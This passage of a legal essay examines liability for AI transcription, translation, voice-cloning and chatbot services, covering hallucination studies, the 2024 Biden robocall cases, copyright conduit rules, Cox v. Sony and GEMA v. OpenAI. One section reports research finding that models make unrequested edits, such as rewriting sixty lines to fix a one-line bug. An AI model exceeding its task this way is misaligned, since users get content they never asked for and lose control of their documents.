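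*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that the invented text appeared more often in recordings with long pauses. It also cites a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3 percent of clips that contained no speech. Much of that text was harmless filler, such as repeated acknowledgments or phrases typical of subtitles. But telephone calls have many pauses, and other developers have trained their own speech recognizers on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass on its defects.

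Newer speech recognizers invent text at very different rates depending on the test. For *HALAS* (2026), human annotators checked transcripts of deliberately difficult audio and found inventions in 21.4 to 43.8 percent of them, depending on the model. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports rates of about 0.01 percent for several recent systems on standard English recordings, but 0.26 to 1.78 percent on speech that mixes languages. The two papers counted inventions differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, a low rate on clear English is weak evidence that a company's captions were accurate for a caller who was mixing two languages on a bad line.

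### Translation and editing, pass after pass

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model works repeatedly on its own output in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had small models, mostly Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate English texts into another language and back a hundred times, using 150 documents from each of three collections. Another model then split each result into single factual claims and checked them against the original. On news articles, Llama lost little through French, but its average rate of loss through Thai was more than four times as high.

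One article began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the text said that a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth round, it said that a small car was getting $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. The number stayed the same, but the currency changed, the person at fault disappeared and the fine became compensation. Few real documents are translated a hundred times, and these models were small for their time, so the result is better evidence of which kinds of detail get lost than of how often a current service would lose them.

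Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested much stronger models on office work. They took real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitles, and gave 19 models pairs of tasks in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model might split a ledger into files by type of expense and then merge them back in date order. Each test chained ten such pairs, or twenty interactions, and a program written for each field compared the final document with the original.

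Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the most content, followed by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4. These three kept between 71.5 and 80.9 percent on average, while the average across all 19 models was about half. Most models kept Python code almost intact. GPT 5.4 kept 91 percent of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) but only 60 percent in documents ten times as long. Letting the models use software tools to edit the files did not help.

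If each pass loses just 1 percent of what it receives, about 82 percent remains after twenty passes (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). Gemini's 80.9 percent is close to that, and GPT 5.4's 71.5 percent works out at about 98.3 percent preserved per pass. The formula assumes a constant rate of loss, which is wrong over longer runs. In a test of a hundred interactions, GPT 5.4 still had 58.7 percent of the content at the end, whereas its rate over the first twenty would have left only about a fifth.

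The formula can also describe two very different services. One damages 1 percent of every document on each pass. The other has a 1 percent chance of ruining a document on each pass and otherwise leaves it intact, so after twenty passes 82 percent of documents are untouched and 18 percent are ruined. Laban and colleagues' results look more like the second. Drops of at least ten points in a single round trip caused about 80 percent of the total loss, and 55 percent of GPT 5.4's runs had at least one such drop. The stronger models also tended to corrupt content instead of deleting it. A wrong ledger entry is harder to notice than a missing one, and someone may act on it.

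Microsoft, where the three researchers work, responded to the attention the paper received with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The notes describe the experiment as a stress test with little human checking, and point out that commercial products can reduce the damage by verifying results between steps. That is fair, and newer models have come out since. The best OpenAI model's score had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 percent in sixteen months.

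### Unrequested changes and automatic checks

Models also make changes that nobody asked for. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. One program needed only a single-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added sixty to produce a working version. Across the leading models, the average excess change was 0.195, on a scale where zero means no more change than the bug required. When the researchers told the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average fell to 0.131 and slightly more of the repairs worked.

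The experiment tested code, but the same behavior in a translated complaint or a "corrected" witness statement would add claims that the user never made. The model would then have generated part of a text that it was asked only to convert. One sentence of instruction removed about a third of the excess in the experiment, which makes it hard for a provider or deployer to argue that nothing could reasonably be done.

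The obvious safeguard is to have another model compare the two versions, much as the receiving telegraph office sent a message back for checking. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested this by changing the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for instance from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", and asking four models whether the meaning had survived. He then had one of the four, Google's Gemma, reword everything around the altered sentence, and asked all four again. Wrong approvals rose by between 23 and 60 percentage points. DeepSeek's model approved 12 of 73 altered passages before the rewording and 60 of 77 after it. In one of those later approvals, it noted the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

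Giving the models a short checklist covering qualifications, negation and frequency cut wrong approvals to at most one per model, except for Gemma, which was judging its own rewording and still passed 19 of 80. Kaliutau planted every error, so his figures show how well the checkers work but not how often rewriting produces such errors by itself. Still, changing "may have taken" to "took" has little effect on a similarity score, even though it matters a great deal to the cashier.

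### Error rates and legal fault

In *McDonald*, the newspaper's knowledge that its dispatches often contained errors counted against it. Published tests can give the same kind of knowledge to a company that sells transcription or translation, and to its business customers. After *Careless Whisper*, a hospital that added Whisper's transcripts of stroke patients to their records without checking them would struggle to argue that an invented sentence was unforeseeable. If tests show that a simple instruction or checklist reduces errors, a company that leaves it out has to explain why.

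An error rate is much weaker evidence about any particular sentence. A 200-word transcript that drops the word "never" preserves 99.5 percent of the words but may reverse the meaning of the sentence in dispute. None of these experiments counted defamatory statements. A public figure suing for defamation must also prove at least recklessness, which a general awareness that software makes mistakes will rarely establish.

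Accuracy does not decide a company's legal role. A telegraph company that delivered every word correctly could still be a publisher, as in *Paton*, and a telephone company would not become one because of a crackling line. One of copyright law's protections expressly requires that material be left unmodified, but libel law has no such condition. Section 230 depends on who provided the unlawful content. If a man writes that a cashier steals and a model translates this faithfully, he provided the accusation. If he writes that she counts the till and the model's Spanish translation says she robs it, he did not provide the accusation, even if the model translates accurately for everyone else.

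In one respect, an AI provider is in a weaker position than Western Union, whose stray dot spoiled only one message. A model that turns a particular name or idiom into an accusation may do so for many users, and its provider can check by rerunning the same input. Once a victim has sent in the original and the faulty version, the provider has a specific error to consider as well as its general error rate.

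## The 2024 Biden voice-clone calls: what the caller, the AI tool and the carrier each answered for

On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election". Biden had not recorded the message, and people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. Software from Eleven Labs, an AI voice company, turned it into speech, and the telephone company Lingo Telecom carried many of the calls. Regulators, prosecutors and voters all brought cases over the calls, but none against Eleven Labs.

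### From a script to 9,581 calls

The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined Kramer, gives the fullest account of how he arranged the calls. On the morning of Saturday, January 20, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. Kramer had included the word "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's "signature catchphrase". The acquaintance made two versions on the Eleven Labs website and sent them back the same morning. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

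The day before he sent the script, Kramer had asked Voice Broadcasting, a robocall firm that used the equipment of its sister company, Life Corporation, to make the calls on Sunday night. Over the weekend he gave it the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters, a starting time and a false caller ID number. The number belonged to Kathleen Sullivan, a former state Democratic Party leader who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name. Voice Broadcasting suggested adding a closing sentence, in a different voice, that told people to call that number to stop further calls. By 7:12 on Sunday evening it had made 9,581 calls. Sullivan began getting calls from strangers and spent the next day correcting the message.

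### What Kramer answered for

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending misleading caller-ID information with intent to defraud or cause harm. It checked 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled it because he had acted deliberately and caused serious harm. The offense was sending a false number. The agency noted that a violation does not depend on what the call says, so an impressionist reading the same script from the same number would also have broken the law. The recording mattered as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive people and as a reason for doubling the fine. Fortune (2024) reported that this was the FCC's first proposed fine involving generative AI.

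New Hampshire charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted organizing the calls but claimed he had wanted to expose a danger. He had also told the magician that nobody could trace a call with a false number. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all counts (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear whether the jurors believed his motive or doubted that the message amounted to voter suppression.

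After his acquittal, Kramer lost a civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the calls, mainly because he never appeared. When a defendant defaults, the court takes the factual claims against them as true. In the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge found him liable under the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall statute and two state election laws, and recommended $7,500 for each voter. The judge explained that the acquittal was no obstacle because a civil claim needs only a preponderance of the evidence. The court entered judgment five months after the acquittal. Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

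The two robocall firms moved to dismiss the same suit, arguing among other things that they had not "initiated" the calls. They lost that motion in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025). The judge thought the closing sentence strongly implied that Voice Broadcasting knew what was in the recording and had noticed that it lacked a required opt-out. By supplying that sentence, the firm had also helped to prepare the message, unlike the telephone company in *Anderson*. Both firms settled by consent judgment in May 2025.

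### AI voices under the robocall statute

The federal robocall statute, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, forbids calls to home lines that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's prior consent, with some exemptions. On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC confirmed that the phrase covers AI-generated voices. FCC Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel argued that this let state attorneys general pursue the people behind such calls and seek damages.

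The ruling made little difference to Kramer, because his message was a recording and so counted as "prerecorded" however he had produced the voice. It matters more for software that generates its side of a conversation during the call. Those calls use no recording, and without the ruling a caller might claim that the voice was not "artificial" either.

The statute also applies only to those who initiate a call, either by taking the steps needed to place it or by having agents who do so. That is how Kramer became liable without dialing a number. Eleven Labs placed no calls and Kramer was not its agent, so the ruling did not change the company's legal position.

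The ruling lost some of its force in June 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court held that trial courts deciding private suits under this statute need not follow the FCC's interpretation. A judge may still agree that a cloned voice is artificial, which is the natural reading of the word, but has to reach that conclusion independently.

### How caller-ID authentication works

Caller ID used to depend on the caller's honesty, because the equipment that places a call can supply any number. Since June 30, 2021, the FCC has required telephone companies to authenticate the number on calls carried over internet-based networks, with some exceptions. The system, known as STIR/SHAKEN, works in four steps.

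1. A customer sends a call to its telephone company, along with the number it wants the recipient to see.
2. The company decides how far it can vouch for that number. Level A means that it knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. Level B means that it knows the customer but has not verified the number. Level C means that it has no relationship with the caller, as when a call comes in from abroad.
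3. The company puts the number and the level into a coded header and signs it, using a digital certificate that identifies the company. The header travels with the call through any other networks on the way.
4. The recipient's telephone company checks the signature and uses the level, along with other information, to decide whether to treat the call as suspicious.

Nobody listens to the call at any stage, so a caller who lies but uses his own number can properly receive an A-level attestation. An honest call from abroad may receive a C-level one.

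### What Lingo paid for

Life Corporation passed 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls to Lingo on January 21, and Lingo signed them all at level A. Lingo later put the total at 13,235, too late for the FCC to check. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls that the agency had verified.

Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed the calls at level A. After a subpoena, it explained that its policy allowed level A for a customer's calls using numbers from other companies if the customer certified that it had a verified link to those numbers. Life had certified this in July 2021 by ticking a box on a one-page form that Lingo had drafted. The FCC found that a telephone company cannot meet its obligation with a blanket form that passes all the checking to the customer.

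According to the FCC's *Order* (2024) approving the August 2024 settlement, Lingo had also relied on earlier research into Life and on 16 years of Life's calling patterns, but it still had not checked whether Life's customers could use Sullivan's number. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and admitted the facts about its signing practices, but did not admit breaking the rules.

It is doubtful that proper checks would have uncovered the hoax, although the FCC thought they probably would have. If Lingo had looked into the number, it would have learned that Life had no right to it, and perhaps asked questions. But it could also have marked the calls B and sent them on without breaching the authentication rule. Recipients' telephone companies might then have blocked or flagged more of the calls, since a false A makes a company less suspicious, but nobody at Lingo would have learned that the recording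 was fake.

In the League's civil suit, Lingo argued that it was a neutral intermediary. Lingo Telecom (2024) cited *Anderson*, *Lunney* and the 1940 *O'Brien* ruling on telegraph companies, and also claimed immunity under Section 230. Lingo had no relationship with Kramer, and it maintained that federal law barred it from reviewing what customers said on its lines. It argued that suing it over caller-ID standards was like holding the Postal Service liable for mail fraud because a delivery truck ran a stop sign.

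The comparison describes the FCC's case well, since Lingo paid for its own violation and not for what the calls said. It is weaker as an argument against the voters' claims, because running a stop sign does not make a fraudulent letter more convincing, whereas a false A-level attestation helped the calls get past a system meant to catch them. Lingo's better argument was that Congress had left these standards to regulators to enforce, so private plaintiffs could not sue over them. The court never ruled on these arguments, because the League and the voters dropped their claims against Lingo for good in March 2025 (League of Women Voters, *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice*, 2025).

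### Duties that do not require listening

Lingo could have had the full protection of *Anderson*, including the conditional privilege, and still owed the FCC $1 million. Its duties under FCC rules concern who its customers are and how they use the network. A telephone company must take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop customers from originating illegal calls, including knowing its customers and exercising due diligence. It can do much of this without listening to the calls, because a robocall is often illegal for reasons unrelated to its message, such as a false number or the lack of consent.

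The settlement turned that general duty into specific checks on customers who buy the kind of connection Life used. Lingo must collect a business's legal name, address and tax number, with supporting records, and find out what it sells. It must also confirm that no court or agency has made a final finding against the customer over robocalls. This check might have mattered with Life, which the League's complaint alleged had been cited for robocall violations before. Lingo may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for calls, and it may give level A only to numbers it issued itself. These terms last three years, until August 2027, and the FCC can extend them by a year for each breach.

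The FCC can also let other providers cut off a careless company. On February 6, 2024, it ordered Lingo to stop originating illegal calls and told all other American voice providers that, if Lingo did not act within 48 hours, they could refuse all of its traffic without liability under the Communications Act or the FCC's rules. For illegal robocalls, regulators have therefore removed much of the risk that the sender will sue, which was half of the telegraph company's difficulty in *Klein*.

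### What a voice company could check

Lingo carried a finished recording that Eleven Labs' software had made. When software reads a script aloud in a stock voice, it converts text to speech and adds almost nothing to the customer's words. Reading the script in Biden's voice adds a false statement about who is speaking, which the FCC listed first among the falsehoods in the calls.

Eleven Labs could argue that Kramer wrote the words and chose the voice, and that its software would have worked the same way for any customer. Judge Gabrielli made a similar point in *Anderson*, that Xerox does not publish what people copy on its machines. But a photocopier reproduces an existing page, and no recording of Biden telling people to skip the primary existed before the magician used the software. A voice company also has no general duty to serve. Because its software has to process the whole script,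 it cannot claim, as Lingo did, that it could not examine the content.

Some of the carrier's duties would transfer easily to an AI voice company, which can identify its customers and keep records of what each account produced. These records would help mostly after the event. The FCC traced the calls from Lingo to Life, then to Voice Broadcasting and Kramer, because each business could name the one before it. Knowing the customer would have done less to prevent the calls, since the magician made the recording, and Kramer maintained that the magician had not known how it would be used.

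Checking the right to use a voice is the closest equivalent to checking the right to use a number. A company could require the person whose voice it is about to clone to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud, then compare that recording with the voice sample. A checkbox where the customer promises to have permission would cost less, but the FCC rejected the same kind of promise when Lingo relied on it. The FCC's caller-ID rules do not apply to voice-cloning companies, although a court deciding whether one had been negligent might find the comparison useful.

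A voice company could also refuse to clone presidents and candidates, or hold back scripts that tell people when to vote. This would block some satire along with the fraud, but a business without a duty to serve is free to accept that. It would also miss some fraud, because the company cannot see the list of voters or the false caller ID, and a script that never mentions an election may look harmless until someone plays it over the telephone. The problem was easy to see in Kramer's script, because its first sentence announced the primary and its last told Democrats that their vote would not matter on Tuesday.

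## Copyright law's definition of a conduit, tested on AI services

In libel law, judges defined a conduit case by case, in disputes over telegrams and telephone calls. For copyright, Congress set the conditions in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, after internet companies sought protection from liability for their customers' copying. Those conditions matter to AI companies because Section 230 excludes intellectual property claims, so it cannot protect them when a chatbot reproduces somebody's song lyrics.

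### Two written definitions

Under Section 512(a) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, a company that transmits, routes or provides connections for material owes no damages for copyright infringement if it meets five conditions.

1. Someone other than the company starts the transmission or directs it.
2. The process is automatic, and the company does not select the material.
3. The company does not select the recipients, except as an automatic response to another person's request.
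4. Outsiders cannot ordinarily reach any copy made along the way, and the intended recipients can reach it for no longer than the transmission reasonably requires.
5. The content passes through without modification.

The company must also fit a definition of "service provider" that covers only connections between "points specified by a user" for "material of the user's choosing". *17.30 Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Limitation on Liability for Transitory Digital Network Communications*, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, requires the company to prove every element of the defense. The storage condition is less strict than it appears, since the Ninth Circuit has accepted fourteen days as short enough.

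A conduit does not have to monitor its customers, but to keep its protection it must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and must reasonably carry it out. This is nearly the reverse of *Anderson*, where the telephone company was protected partly because it had a duty to keep serving customers like Donald Jackson.

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, in the text published by the Council of the EU, has a shorter test. Under Article 4, a "mere conduit" transmits information provided by a user or gives access to a network. It is not liable for that information if it does not start the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. It may store the information only for as long as the transmission reasonably requires. The exemption covers every kind of illegal content, including libel and pirated music.

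The European rules are more lenient about changes to the material. Recital 21, part of the law's explanatory preamble, allows "manipulations of a technical nature" that leave the integrity of the information intact, while section 512(a) has no such language. Under Article 7, a company also does not lose the exemption merely by looking for illegal material in good faith, which settles the problem that Prodigy faced in 1995. Under both laws, a court can still order a conduit to help stop an infringement.

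### A router, a transcription service and a chatbot

The table applies the five American conditions to a router that returns a copyrighted song's lyrics from another company's model, a service that transcribes a recording of the song, and a chatbot asked for the lyrics.

| Condition | Router | Transcription service | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else starts the transmission | Passes | Passes | Passes if it only answers requests |
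| Automatic, with no selection of material | Passes | Passes | Disputed |
| No selection of recipients | Passes if the user names the model | Passes | Passes if it only replies to the user |
| No lasting copy | Depends on what it saves | Fails if users can reopen old transcripts | Fails if users can reopen old chats |
| Content unmodified | Passes if it adds and removes nothing | Doubtful, even if accurate | Fails |

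The router comes closest to being a conduit. Its customers do not write the answers they receive, but an internet provider is a conduit even for web pages its customers did not write.

A router can lose conduit status through extra features, such as choosing the model itself to save money. Section 512(a) allows an automatic choice of recipient, but the company must still connect points that the user specified, and a user who asked only for a cheap answer has arguably specified just one. Article 4 has no express exception for automatic choices. The router's owner could reply that the user is the recipient of the answer whichever model produced it. That is a good argument about the answer, but it is weaker for the prompt, because the recipient there is the model the router chose.

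Converting a request from one company's technical format to another's should fall within recital 21, but editing is riskier. A router that adds its own instructions to the prompt, trims old parts of a conversation or masks words in the answer has modified the content. If the router saves one customer's answer and gives it to the next person who asks the same question, it also breaks the fourth condition.

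A cloud company that rents computers to a customer, who installs a model on them, is storing the customer's material. Section 512(c) and Article 6 of the European act protect this storage on stricter terms than those for conduits, and require the company to act quickly once it learns of an infringement. Other hosts offer models that they have installed themselves. When a user asks one of those models for a song, the host's computers produce the lyrics, so the host is neither passing on somebody else's answer nor storing something the user supplied. Section 512(n) requires courts to judge each function separately, so a firm could be a conduit for requests it forwards and have no such protection for the models it runs.

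The transcription service's best argument is that the content of a speech is its words, so writing them down changes only the form. A telephone network also changes the form when it turns a voice into digital signals, but it turns them back into a voice at the other end, while a transcript leaves the voice out. Copyright law has also long given authors control over some changes of form. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) quotes an 1870 act that let authors reserve the right to translate their works. Even a perfect transcript might therefore count as modified, and speech recognition errors would further weaken the service's argument.

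Oddly, a company that captions telephone calls might escape liability when a caller slanders somebody, yet fall outside section 512(a) when the caller reads out a copyrighted poem. It has a better chance of protection in Europe, where it could argue that accurate captions preserve the integrity of what the caller said.

When a user asks a chatbot for song lyrics, the user chooses the song but does not supply its words, so the company has no material to carry from one point to another. This problem is more basic than any of the five conditions. Article 4 covers only information that a user provides, and recital 18 excludes information that comes from the service itself. The company could still argue that it meets the second condition because no employee picks the words of an answer, but it did choose the data that the model learned from. A chatbot is closer to being a conduit when a user pastes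 in a text and asks for it back unchanged. It is further from being one if, on its own initiative, it emails the lyrics to someone the user never mentioned.

### Cox v. Sony: a conduit without the safe harbor

A company that fails to meet these conditions can still argue under section 512(l) that it did not infringe. The Supreme Court relied on that provision in 2026 when it cleared an internet provider that had lost the statutory protection.

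In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent Cox Communications more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy that began with warnings. In those years, it closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. In an earlier case, the Fourth Circuit had held that Cox did not qualify for the safe harbor because it had not reasonably carried out a policy for repeat infringers. In Sony's case, a jury found Cox liable for its subscribers' infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion.

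The Supreme Court reversed 9–0 on March 25, 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable, meaning liable for helping a user infringe, only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or sold a service "tailored to infringement", with no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve particular subscribers the company knows are infringing is not enough.

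Thomas built the rule from two older cases. In 1984 the Court refused to hold Sony liable for what people recorded on its Betamax video recorder. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software and courted former users of Napster, which the courts had effectively shut down. The record labels argued that Congress would not have put a safe harbor in the 1998 act unless internet providers were otherwise liable. Thomas answered that the act only created new defenses.

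Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept open other grounds of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She thought Cox lacked the necessary intent because it could see that someone had infringed through a household's connection, but not who. She also objected that the ruling left internet providers with no reason to satisfy the safe harbor.

Law professors Cotropia and Gibson accept in *Getting Online Copyright Right* (2026) that an internet provider would now escape liability even if a customer announced a plan to pirate music. They point out that the same is true of power and telephone companies. Ochoa objects that a video recorder leaves its maker's control when it is sold, while a service provider has a continuing relationship with each customer and can end it.

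Ochoa's objection is stronger against an AI provider than against Cox. A chatbot company can usually tell which account asked for the lyrics, and its own computers processed the request and the reply. Sotomayor's reason for clearing Cox would therefore help it little. Thomas's rule would still help, because it does not depend on what the company knows.

### What Cox changes for AI companies

The *Cox* ruling soon led the *New York Times* and other news publishers to drop their theory that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), the judge then refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add a new version of the claim against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause. Midjourney, an image generator that film studios have sued, argued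 in July that the ruling also defeats the studios' claim over its users' pictures, since there is no evidence that it encouraged users to make infringing images (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026).

Music publishers sued Anthropic because its model Claude produced their lyrics. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a judge at first dismissed their claims about users' infringement because the possibility that unidentified users might ask for lyrics did not prove that any had infringed. The publishers amended their complaint, and in October 2025 the judge let the claims proceed. In Loeb & Loeb's summary, the publishers now alleged that Anthropic knowingly allowed Claude to output the lyrics and benefited financially. Since *Cox*, knowingly allowing the output no longer establishes contributory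 liability without evidence of encouragement or tailoring.

A missing filter alone would not supply that evidence. The Court counted Grokster's failure to develop filters against it, but only alongside other signs of an unlawful purpose. A chatbot with many lawful uses is also hard to describe as tailored to infringement. Plaintiffs have had more success by focusing on one feature of a product. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a suit in which NVIDIA compared its toolkit for building language models to Cox's internet service. The toolkit allegedly included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books. The judge refused to dismiss the claim, which the plaintiffs have yet to prove.

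*Cox* also did not change vicarious liability, which applies to a company that can control the infringement and profits directly from it, whatever the company knows or intends. The Fourth Circuit had found Cox not vicariously liable because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. Chatbot subscriptions often charge a flat fee too, but copyright owners can argue that access to lyrics or film characters helps attract customers. An AI provider also controls its model's answers far more closely than Cox controls what travels over its lines.

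*Cox* concerns a company's liability for somebody else's infringement, so it gives an AI company no defense if the company itself made the copy.

### Who makes the copy when a machine obeys a user

Making a copy without permission can infringe copyright even if the copier meant no harm. A network that automatically copied every message would therefore infringe constantly unless the law treated its users as the ones doing the copying. American courts usually avoid this result by requiring "volitional conduct", meaning that a direct infringer must have caused the copy by its own act.

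The idea comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, posted writings by the movement's founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to an online discussion group. He connected through a small bulletin board that reached the internet through Netcom, whose computers automatically copied his messages and kept them for eleven days. Judge Ronald Whyte held that Netcom had not directly infringed, because direct infringement required "some element of volition or causation", which was missing when somebody else merely used the company's system to make a copy. He compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it, much as Judge Gabrielli had compared the telephone company to Xerox. However, Whyte left open whether Netcom was contributorily liable for doing nothing after it received complaints, a claim that would probably fail after *Cox*.

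The rule can protect a company that has no safe harbor. In 2017 the Fifth Circuit considered photographs of celebrities that users had posted on HairTalk, a forum. The forum's operator had not designated the agent that section 512(c) requires to receive complaints, according to the opinion reproduced by Hall Approved. The operator still won because the users had done the copying.

The Second Circuit extended this idea in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually known as *Cablevision*. The cable company planned a video recorder that let customers choose programs from home and stored the recordings on hard drives in the company's buildings. The court held that the customer made the copy by pressing the button. It distinguished asking an employee, who decides to make the copy, from giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. The court also considered that Cablevision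 chose which channels to carry but not the individual programs, whereas a video-on-demand service selects each film in advance.

A company can be responsible for what its automated system does at a user's request. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company streaming broadcast television was itself performing the programs, although its subscribers chose what to watch and the rest was automated. The majority relied heavily on Aereo's resemblance to the cable systems that Congress had meant to cover, so the decision may not apply far beyond television.

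Whether a chatbot acts as a conduit depends on the request. A user who pastes in a poem and asks for a clean copy is using the software much like a photocopier. If a user types only a song's title, the company's system has to supply the lyrics. The company could reply that it gathered its training text in bulk and never picked that song, just as Cablevision never picked a program. But Cablevision's customers were recording broadcasts that the company was already entitled to send them. The chatbot's user receives lyrics that nobody had sent them before, so the service looks more like video on demand offering an unlicensed film.

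### GEMA v. OpenAI: the argument that users are responsible

A German court decided this question directly on November 11, 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine German authors. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific texts, and that users produce the chatbot's output and are responsible for it.

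The Regional Court of Munich I rejected both arguments. It held that the model contained copies of the lyrics because simple prompts could retrieve most of the words, even though the model stored them as probabilities spread across its parameters. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found a further act of copying each time the chatbot delivered the lyrics to a user. Germany's exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data, but not the lyrics' presence in the model or in its answers.

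In GEMA's lawsuit against OpenAI, the court held that "the defendants, not the users" were responsible for the output. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives the court's reasons in English. The prompts were simple, while OpenAI ran the models, had chosen the lyrics as training data, and was responsible for how the models were built and what they had memorized. The court therefore found that the models had significantly influenced the output and generated its specific content.

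The finding about memorization matters here because, if the lyrics were already in the model, the user's request only brought them out, which makes it hard to call the user the author of the copy. If OpenAI had been right that nothing was stored, it could have argued more plausibly that the text came into existence because the user asked for it. But the court's point about simple prompts would still have counted against OpenAI, since a request for a song's words contributes almost nothing to them.

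The reasoning does not apply equally to every business. A router that forwards the request chose neither the training data nor the model's design. Neither did a company that hosts a model trained elsewhere, but on the court's view of memorization, that company has the copied lyrics on its own computers, so it may need a separate defense. The ruling also leaves room for a different result when users do more to produce the output, for example by supplying half a song and repeatedly prompting a model that does not readily complete it.

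The court granted GEMA an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a separate claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters had violated their personality rights, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). This was a first-instance judgment, and OpenAI could still appeal when Euronews (2025) reported it.

The same court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against Suno, a service that makes songs from short written instructions. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages. The court found infringement in Suno's outputs, its training and the model itself, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of a recording but still contains the song (law firm's summary, quoted in The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). Neither ruling binds American judges, who would start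 from *Netcom* and *Cablevision*. They could still reach the same result on similar facts, because the *Cablevision* court also considered who had chosen the content, and a user who types a song's title has not supplied any of its lyrics or music.

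## Bouck and Suddeth v. Meta: spreading an advertisement and writing one

The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics because its models, not the users, had supplied them. For most claims outside intellectual property, American courts ask a similar question under Section 230, which protects an online service only against liability for information that somebody else provided. On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco applied that rule in two suits against Meta over fake advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. He dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta* because the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta had spread the scammers' ads. He let *Bouck v. Meta* continue because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's software had written part of the ads, but he dismissed that suit in June for a different reason.

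### Two frauds of the same type

In both schemes, ads on Facebook and Instagram used the name and face of a financial expert to draw people into WhatsApp groups, where scammers urged them to buy a little-known stock. The buying pushed up the price, the scammers' partners sold, and the price collapsed.

John Suddeth, an investment professional in Florida, was one of the people whose names the scammers used. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), ads for Pheton Holdings used his photograph and made-up quotations. In the WhatsApp group, someone posing as him predicted that the stock would reach $45 to $50 that week. On July 29, 2025, the stock lost about 90 percent of its value within minutes. Suddeth and other financial professionals sued Meta over the use of their identities.

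The *Bouck* plaintiffs had bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. *Bouck v. Meta Complaint* (2026) put the proposed class's total losses at more than $300 million. One ad showed Kevin O'Leary, a businessman known from the television show *Shark Tank*. Another showed Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, apparently offering free training with "95% accuracy" and daily returns of 30 to 40 percent.

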